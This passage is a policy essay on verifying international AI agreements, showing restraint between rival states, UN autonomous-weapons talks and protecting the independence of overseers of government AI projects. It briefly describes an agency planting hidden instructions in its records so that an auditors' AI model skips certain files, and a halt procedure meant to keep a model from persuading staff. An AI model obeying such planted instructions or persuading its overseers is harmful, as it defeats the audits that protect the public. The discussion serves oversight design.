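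The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no such exemption. Its inspectors verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. The United States was the last to finish destroying its stockpile, in 2023. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none has. The convention's weak point is what states do not declare. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 Syrian production facilities, but in September 2024 their director general could not call Syria's declaration accurate and complete, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

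Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's military bases. To distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked similar in its canister, inspectors used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable test, because nobody can yet examine a model and reliably predict whether it will cause harm.

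### Counting chips

Researchers have therefore concentrated on chips, the part of AI that most resembles plutonium. Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories, fill large buildings and use a lot of power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that a state uses its declared chips as it says and checking that it has no large undeclared projects.

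Suppose a state declares a data centre with 20,000 chips and says the chips are only used to answer customers' questions. In a 30-day month, they can supply 14.4 million chip-hours. If power meters show that the chips were busy for 12 million chip-hours and the declared work accounts for 9 million, the state has to explain the other 3 million. Inspectors can also rerun a random sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match.

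Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for states to check each other's AI development. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. A determined state could probably get round the technical methods until engineers improve them a great deal. The methods that rely on people need little new technology, and a defector did more than satellites did to expose Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme.

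A military is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read its code. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a method that doesn't require this access. Both sides inspect a test program, which then runs on private data and reveals only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried it. Harack thinks the existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models but would not trust it to keep state secrets from the United States or China. To protect such secrets, he proposes a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee.

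Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
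| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They based these ratings on the pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss, that efficiency may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. Their low rating for weapons is easy to understand, because a drone's owner could load different software the day after an inspection.

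Large training runs are also only a proxy for the dangerous systems that states fear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) focuses on them because people understand the dangers of AI too poorly to write a rule against dangerous systems directly. A limit on large training runs would do little to prevent harm from a smaller model that picks bombing targets badly.

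### What inspectors would miss

Smaller secret data centres are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures size in H100s, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually spot. A site a tenth as large can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure is based on one test, in which software that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

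These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. If a state does hide sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Researchers have narrowed the search by using sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 sites of 10,000 chips each. They do not consider legal objections or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so real inspections would probably be harder. But intelligence agencies may see more than public researchers can.

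Efficiency gains make a hidden project easier. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a project needs N chips today and the requirement falls r-fold a year, then after t years it needs

N ÷ rᵗ

If the number of chips needed for a project falls by a factor of 3 each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips now would need only 10,000 in roughly two years. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, that would take about seven months. A site with 10,000 chips is about the smallest that satellites reliably find. Negotiators would have to keep lowering any limit on computing power, and each reduction would add more sites to inspect.

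Counting chips helps much less once a model exists. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a few chips can run a model that took 100,000 to train. Even a state that had deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copy remained. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to stop anyone from training such models. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict international limits, but the problem of copies exists whether or not one agrees with that aim.

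Barnett also warns that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in their military data centres, which would recreate the nuclear exemption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would require operators of declared sites to switch off chips if inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing. An army that relied on those chips for defence would be unlikely to agree.

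### How a leading state might show restraint

Inspections show what a state is doing now, but a rival may be more afraid of what that state will do once it is far ahead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure such a rival. They consider a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead across all forms of power that would let a state get its way indefinitely. Such a lead may be technically impossible, but a government that feared a rival would gain one might start a war to prevent it, even at the risk of a nuclear exchange. Patell and Guest define "trampling" as using such a lead to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to. They argue that restraint would serve American interests, because the United States would also suffer in a preventive war.

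They give two reasons why a promise of restraint is hard to believe. The power-shift problem is that a penalty that would deter a state today may not deter it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions change, because new leaders take office or power changes the existing ones.

One possible remedy is a costly signal, an action whose cost conveys a state's intentions or changes what it will later have reason to do. Patell and Guest compare four kinds:

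| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness for showing restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | A dominant state may no longer need a good reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money to mobilise troops | An aggressive state would pay too, to avoid an attack |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | The same |
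| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds | The assets may be worth less than the gains from trampling |

Their simplest model resembles the condition for an official's promise, except that a breach is certain to come to light. Let V be what an aggressive state would gain by trampling its rival, and m the cost it would pay for breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if

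m ≥ V

Let V be what a state gains by trampling its rival, and m what it loses by breaking its promise not to. If V is 100 and m is 30, breaking the promise still brings a net gain of 70, so the rival has no reason to believe it. If m is 120, even an aggressive state does better by keeping its word. A sunk cost of 30 would not change the state's incentives, because the state bears it either way and would still be 100 better off if it trampled its rival.

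A foreclosure guarantee would remove the option of trampling. The United States might, for example, build only AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or that refuse to. Patell and Guest find serious problems with this. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to verify that the known models have these limits and that no secret models exist. A model that does ordinary science could still make discoveries that lead to weapons, and a safe model might help build an unsafe successor.

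Some of Patell and Guest's ideas are deliberately speculative. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that it would lose them if it attacked. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy strikes, or a mechanism that cuts power to its military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. But a dominant United States might seize its chips back, and either side might fool the sensors. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and they are not sure that it should.

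Patell and Guest suggest more ordinary measures for the near future. Developers could train models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. The Pentagon could brief more than a few committee leaders on its most secret AI-derived weapons, and Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The last two measures would also strengthen oversight at home, and a foreign government might trust a president whom Congress can check, as lenders came to trust the English crown once Parliament could check it. Patell and Guest warn that special rules for AI-derived weapons could convince a rival that such weapons are close.

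They think the measures would probably not completely reassure a rival that is sure the United States will gain, and wants to use, a decisive advantage. Even then, credible restraint might be feasible with major policy efforts and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which the rival is unsure.

An example with invented numbers shows why uncertainty helps. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States trampled it and 40 if it went to war to prevent this. It has reason to attack only if it puts the chance of being trampled above 40 per cent. Suppose it sees an 80 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would get one, and a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then use it. The combined chance is about 45 per cent, so the rival attacks. If modest reassurance lowers the 70 to 60,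 the combined chance falls to 38 per cent and the rival does not attack. However, nobody can measure these beliefs in a real government. A country that no longer fears for its survival may also still face bullying.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Actual agreements on military AI are much weaker than these proposals. On November 21, 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, agreed to "elaborate" an accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, but the expert group assigned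 the work may recommend one, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The talks had something to build on. In September nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text that defines these weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The dispute was mainly over whether to make rules binding. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* collects accounts of the main positions:

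- The United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. It argues that the law of war already covers these weapons and that states can update voluntary rules faster than a treaty.
- Russia raised objections over procedure that led to the cancellation of some sessions. Diplomats accused it of deliberately stalling, while they said the Americans had looked for a consensus.
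- Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement. Reports conflict on France and Germany, which one account puts in the same group and another among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

Israel also opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The American point about speed is reasonable, since a treaty from 2015 would barely have covered today's drones, but states can abandon voluntary rules as quickly as they can update them.

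Most governments support negotiations on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly has passed three resolutions on these weapons, with 152 votes in favour in 2023, 166 in 2024 and 164 (with 6 against) in December 2025. The 2024 resolution did not order treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, opposed this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a call for negotiations with the support of 163 states, but such resolutions are not binding.

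In December 2025 the Assembly also called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so they were probably objecting to the resolution's terms rather than the principle.

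Voluntary declarations on military AI have similar limits. The United States launched one in 2023 that calls for testing, legal reviews and the ability to switch systems off. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China declined. None of these declarations provides for inspections. The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding, but it does not cover national defence.

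### Promises between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. This covers only the decision, so an AI system could still give a president a false warning of an attack. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to see who or what makes the decision.

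President Trump and Xi went somewhat further in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to involve humans in any military decision AI makes and not to let it act autonomously in "major military actions".

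China's state news agency gave a vaguer account. It reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Even Bessent's version leaves open what counts as "major". A single drone strike might not count, although thousands could amount to a war.

### Whether rivalry helps

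Rivals have the most to gain from checking each other, since each fears that the other will cheat, but they also have the most to hide. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but their inspectors did not begin routine visits to each other's missile bases until 1988, 25 years later. In the meantime they relied heavily on satellites, which did not need the other side's permission. The United States and China are roughly at the hotline stage on AI. If the higher estimates of efficiency gains are right, data centres will become too small to find in less than 25 years.

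A state that thinks it is winning has little reason to accept limits. Trump said in September that the United States led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", meaning "super intelligence", his administration's term. Bessent insists that the race and the promise of human control are separate matters, but the inspections that could verify such a promise might also reveal how advanced each side is. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted intrusive inspections only after both had far more warheads than they needed. If China caught up, both it and the United States might find American offers more attractive.

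For now, rivalry probably makes states more likely to spy on each other and less likely to allow each other's inspections. The promises with the best chance of success are those that neither side has much reason to break, such as keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons. Even long-established cooperation is under strain. The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

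The new incident channel could still become a modest check if each side agreed to report, within days, any military AI failure near the other's forces. If a Chinese drone swerved towards an American ship and Beijing reported a software fault, the US Navy could compare the reported time and course with its own radar records. A series of accurate reports would give each government some evidence of the other's honesty without either having to let inspectors into its data centres.

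## Keeping the overseers independent

Rival states can check a few military uses of AI, but most overseers belong to the state whose programmes they examine. Officials can dismiss them, leave their posts empty or cut their budgets, so the overseers need protection. Whoever protects them gains power over them and may need oversight too.

### Hurwicz's ways out of the regress

Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. Models in this field often assume that people choose only among the moves the rules allow. In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) considered what happens when they can also cheat. He called enforcement successful when people do better by following the rules than by breaking them. Successful enforcement gets harder as cheating spreads,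 because a normally law-abiding person may lose out by obeying rules that everyone else breaks.

Juvenal's question suggests that enforcing rules would require an endless line of guards. Hurwicz replied that, in practice, people mostly obey many rules, and he described several ways the line can end.

A device can sometimes replace a guard, like the spikes in some car parks that slash the tyres of anyone who drives out through the wrong exit. Hurwicz thought this was perhaps the least important case. A geofence on a weapon works similarly, but someone can still change its settings.

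The line of guardians can also end with an honest person. Hurwicz used the word "intervenors" for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or respect to discourage it in others. He thought they were rare but real, and gave certain judges as an example. A society that relies on intervenors has to recognise them in advance and put them in office.

Elections can help keep inspectors in check even if no official is honest. If inspectors take bribes and their elected supervisors ignore it, voters can remove the supervisors, which gives the next ones a selfish reason to control the inspectors. This assumes voters find out about the bribes, which is a lot to assume about a classified programme.

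Ambition may also be enough to motivate overseers. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Unelected senior judicial officials set up a sting operation that led to arrests. The operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame, so they may well have acted out of self-interest.

In another of Hurwicz's examples, the guards form a ring. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. The ring removes the need for a trustworthy guard at the end of a chain. Hurwicz assumed that watching a guard is enough to keep him honest, but three guards who agreed to split the treasure would have no reason to report one another.

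The offices of US inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, already review the quality of one another's audits regularly. But the president can dismiss the inspectors general of all the largest agencies, so a threat from him could silence the whole group.

### Five overseers and one source

Suppose a committee, a court, an auditor, an inspector general and a newspaper each have a 40 per cent chance of catching a particular abuse. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

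1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

Now suppose all five rely on the same agency's records, and the agency cuts off access half the time. They catch nothing when they have no records, so the chance halves, from 92 per cent to about 46 per cent. The table compares this with some alternatives.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone catches the abuse |
|---|---|
| Five overseers with reliable information | 92% |
| Five that share one source, which fails half the time | 46% |
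| Ten that share the same unreliable source | 50% |
| Five with separate sources, each of which fails half the time | 67% |
| Two with reliable information | 64% |

Five more overseers raise the chance by only about four percentage points, and no number could raise it above 50 per cent while they share that source. Two overseers with reliable information do better than ten without it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that what overseers have in common can matter more than how many there are.

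The same reasoning applies when overseers share an employer or funder. Anyone designing an oversight system could list who appoints each body, who pays it, who gives its staff security clearances and where it gets its information. If the same official appears in every entry, the system has a single point of failure.

### Vacancies, budgets, capture and expertise

A government that wants to avoid the publicity of dismissing an overseer can wait for the overseer's term to end and appoint no replacement. If a board needs a minimum number of members to act, enough empty seats will stop its work. A law can let members stay until their successors arrive, or let somebody else make the appointment if the government leaves a seat empty for several months.

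Budget cuts attract even less attention. The average inspector general's office in a US Cabinet department has shrunk by 19 per cent since the end of 2024, according to a Partnership for Public Service report described in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2025 that the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees, controlled its staff and resources. A legislature can fund an overseer directly for several years at a time, although a later legislature can still cut the amount.

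An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the people it watches. This can happen without a bribe, because an inspector may hope for a job with the agency's main supplier. The NSA has a similar conflict of interest when it tests models that it also wants to use. A law can require inspectors to wait a few years before working for the agency or its suppliers, and to rotate between programmes. But people with AI skills can earn far more in industry, and a long waiting period may lead them to refuse the job.

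An overseer without enough expertise depends on the agency it oversees to explain the system. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, doubts that the Pentagon's inspector general or Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has the technical depth to judge an advanced AI project. People who know both AI and auditing are rare. Forethought wants Congress to train its staff, hire technologists through fellowships and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress stopped funding in 1995.

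None of this helps if officials can dismiss the overseer. Congress had passed a law to make inspectors general harder to dismiss, and President Trump tested it in 2025 by dismissing several of them.

### The removals of 2025

On January 24, 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. They received two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, but he gave neither. Congress added these requirements in 2022 because Trump had fired two inspectors general in 2020 (The Washington Times, 2025).

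Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued. The Justice Department argued that the president may remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions", since the law puts the notice requirement and the removal power in separate sentences, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, Government Executive (2025) reports. But she refused to reinstate the inspectors general, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. In July 2026 both sides were preparing to ask her for a final judgment.

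In the inequality for when a promise holds, the chance of detection (p) was 1, because everyone knew about the dismissals, but the penalty (S) was close to zero. A notice rule can slow a president down and make him explain himself, but only if breaking it has consequences. Congress could have made a dismissal without notice legally void, which would at least have kept the inspectors at work for another month.

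Three days before those dismissals, the White House had emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. The board has up to five members and reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect Americans' rights. LeBlanc and Felten refused, and Trump dismissed them, although he had nominated them in his first term. That left the board with one Republican and too few members to act formally, according to Midpage, a legal research service.

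The law that governs the board does not mention dismissal. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered the board to take both men back. He reasoned that a nonpartisan board of experts could not work as Congress intended if the president could dismiss its members at will (Nextgov/FCW, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit suspended his order that summer. The court held that the president can generally dismiss officials of this rank unless Congress clearly provides otherwise (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

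The appeal reached oral argument in November 2026. The two men's lawyer argued that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the president's executive office and deleting an important clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, warns that the outcome could affect other agencies. No ruling had been reported by mid-November.

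The board's staff have kept working, and in April 2026 they published a long report on Section 702 surveillance. The Volokh Conspiracy describes it as a strong case for renewal, although the report also questions parts of the programme. Its findings may be sound, but the president also wanted to renew the programme, and readers would have had more reason to trust the report's praise if the board had included several members from both parties, who could have published a dissent.

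### The case for letting presidents dismiss overseers

Inspectors general are unelected, so somebody must be able to remove one who wastes money, pursues a grudge or leaks secrets. Otherwise the inspector becomes the unguarded guard that Juvenal worried about. If the president has the power of removal, voters can at least hold the president responsible for the decision.

The US Supreme Court adopted a version of this argument on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It ruled six to three that Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of many independent agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials who use the president's power must be removable to stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent,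 Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

Roberts describes a chain of guards that ends with the voters, much like one of Hurwicz's solutions. This chain works poorly when an official's job is to tell voters what the president is doing. If the president can dismiss the people who would report an unlawful AI programme, voters may never learn of it. Voters also have less power over a president in his second term, who cannot run again, although they can still vote against his party.

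The privacy board is a harder case for the government than the trade commission because the board mostly investigates and advises. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve (the central bank). Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) reports that in a separate ruling that day, the justices let a Federal Reserve governor stay in office while her case continued.

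Roberts wrote in the decision that Congress may still set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The GAO is such an agency. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. Britain's chief auditor has similar protection, and removing him takes a vote of both houses of Parliament.

Moving overseers to the legislature limits their power, because an auditor who works for Congress can inspect and report but generally cannot give orders to an executive agency. American law therefore now tends to force a choice between an overseer with binding power, whom the president can probably dismiss, and one with a secure post who can only report.

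### Designing a government-led AI project

That choice would be most serious if the US government took over the development of the most advanced AI. Private companies build the leading American models today, but in 2024 a congressional advisory commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level AI. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable, and asks how to make it safer if it happens.

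She would have a civilian board of technical experts make major safety decisions. The project would need the board's approval before training a large model, after the main training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more data or systems. Each time, the project's engineers would present evidence that the next step was safe, and the board could approve it only by a supermajority. The board would have no say over strategy, such as how to negotiate with China.

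Any worried engineer could also stop a training run, much as Toyota lets its factory workers stop a production line. One designated person with no contact with the model would carry out the halt, so that the model could not persuade them to ignore the request. The engineer might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. These requirements would limit the damage a saboteur could do by stopping work. The president could order a halt too, but the board would decide when to resume.

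Hastings-Woodhouse would model appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which inspects nuclear weapons plants. The Senate confirms its members, and no more than three of the five may come from one party. That board can only give advice, however, so she wants Congress to give the AI board binding power. She wrote nine months before *Trump v. Slaughter*. After that ruling, a president could probably dismiss members of a board with so much power over an executive project.

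A carefully drafted law could restore some of the protection. Suppose the law requires four votes out of five seats before the project may continue. If the president dismisses two members who object and leaves their seats empty, the other three don't have enough votes, so the project stops. If the law instead requires four-fifths of the members in office, those three can approve the project by themselves. Empty seats stopped the privacy board from acting, but surveillance continued. Congress could write the AI law so that vacancies stop the project. The president could still appoint two loyal replacements, but the Senate would have to confirm them.

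Choosing experts is difficult even for people with honest intentions. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. Those who knew the concepts tended to see more danger. A board of only catastrophic risk specialists might therefore lean towards caution, while one chosen for general research achievements might not recognise a serious threat. A board that included both groups, along with some engineers who have tested weapons or aircraft, would be easier to justify.

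### Audits and expiry dates

For audits, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created to oversee spending on Afghanistan's reconstruction. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. She wants this team to have no part in managing the risk, because people who want to continue may persuade themselves the danger is small. But she admits that no established method exists for making such estimates.

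She would also separate the builders from the analysts who track China's progress, since builders can justify haste by exaggerating a rival's lead. Some Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to take too many risks.

Hastings-Woodhouse's study does not cover the wider danger of concentrated power. She does want a plan for stopping insiders who use the project's AI to seize power, but she assigns it to a government body that might answer to the plotters. Someone outside the executive should hold a copy of the plan. The plan should also cover a coup led by the president, since an internal auditor could hardly stop one.

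Forethought adds mandatory external audits and sunset clauses, which end a project's legal authority on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The GAO, whose auditors don't depend on the president for their jobs, could conduct one of these audits if Congress gave it the staff and access. Congress could then fund the project for six months at a time and read the audit report before voting on the next payment. The auditors would not give the project orders, but its funding would stop unless Congress voted to continue it.

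An expiry date has little effect if the work continues anyway, as it has since Section 702 lapsed. For an AI project, the law would need to settle who keeps the trained model after the deadline and whether anyone may run it. Otherwise officials could stop training new models but keep using their most powerful one. Legislators might also feel unable to let the project lapse if they believed China was close behind.

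### One project or several

According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a single national project would have a clear safety advantage, because it could set one standard for when to pause without the risk that a less careful American competitor would overtake it. Companies have weakened their safeguards for fear of being overtaken. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train or release models until it had adequate safety measures, and that its chief scientist said such promises no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A single project would still face pressure from foreign rivals.

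Having several AI projects instead of one would make it harder for a single group to control all the most powerful AI, but it would also make an accident more likely. Suppose each project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic accident and a 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of people who would misuse it, and that all these risks are independent. Going from one project to three raises the chance of at least one accident from 10 per cent to about 27 per cent, and lowers the chance that such people control every project from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

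The better choice therefore depends partly on whether one accident would ruin everyone, and whether other projects could resist one that usurpers had captured. Competition could also make each project less careful, which would make accidents more likely. If all three projects answered to the same defence secretary, the chance of losing control of all three could return to about 10 per cent, leaving the country with the dangers of a race and little protection against a coup.

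As a compromise, two or three developers could follow the same rules on when to pause, under the same inspectors, while different branches of government had access to their models. Forethought similarly wants guarantees of access so that no single company controls everything the project needs. More people could steal or misuse the models under this arrangement, so it would need stronger security than a single site.

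### AI tools for auditors

Inspectors cannot read everything that thousands of AI agents write, so they will probably need AI themselves. Forethought wants to adapt existing tools for checking AI work at companies and test them in classified settings. A model could compare a million log entries with their legal approvals and list the mismatches for an auditor.

AI tools can make separate overseers dependent on the same supplier. If the GAO, the inspectors general and the surveillance court all use the same company's model, they may all miss the same kind of abuse. They could also all lose it at once during a political dispute, as parts of the NSA lost Anthropic's Mythos 5. Auditors should have at least two suppliers and keep a copy of one model on computers they control.

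An agency could also try to deceive the tool, for example by hiding instructions in its records for the model to ignore certain files. Human auditors should therefore read a random sample of the records the model has cleared, although a small sample will probably miss a single improper search.

Auditors also need oversight, because a tool that can read an agency's records can also read the personal data in them. Their searches should go into a log that a court or another audit office can inspect. Foreign audit offices have reviewed the GAO's work, and allies could also review its AI tools, using test records that contain no secrets.

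### Watchdogs outside the state

Some proposals look for overseers outside both government and industry. Just Security published one by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. The author wants a network of independent boards, campaign groups, university laboratories and councils of users to hold AI developers and governments to account.

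Meta's board shows what this can achieve and where it falls short. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, and the board publishes an assessment of how Meta responds to its broader recommendations. But Meta chose many of the first members and still provides all of the board's money. The author, who has an obvious interest in defending the board, says this has not compromised its independence, but proposes an industry-wide fund to reduce the dependence on one company. Members now recruit their own successors, which protects them from Meta but also makes it hard for outsiders to replace a board that no longer serves its purpose.

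Meta's Oversight Board would be hard to copy for military AI. Meta agreed to obey the board, but an army would be much less likely to do so. Members without security clearances could not see the important records, and the government could withdraw the clearances of members who had them. A board funded by AI companies would also be poorly placed to judge programmes that those companies supply.

Public watchdogs can do more with information already open to them. Forethought suggests an automated tracker of executive orders, emergency declarations, AI purchases and decisions to reclassify documents, along with systematic freedom-of-information requests. It doubts how much difference this would make, especially for secret programmes.

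Such a group could also watch the official overseers. Using only public sources, it could often count vacant inspector posts, compare audit budgets from year to year, and track which reports were due to Congress and which ones agencies published late or not at all. The group might be biased or depend on a donor, but a rival group or a newspaper could check its findings against the same sources.
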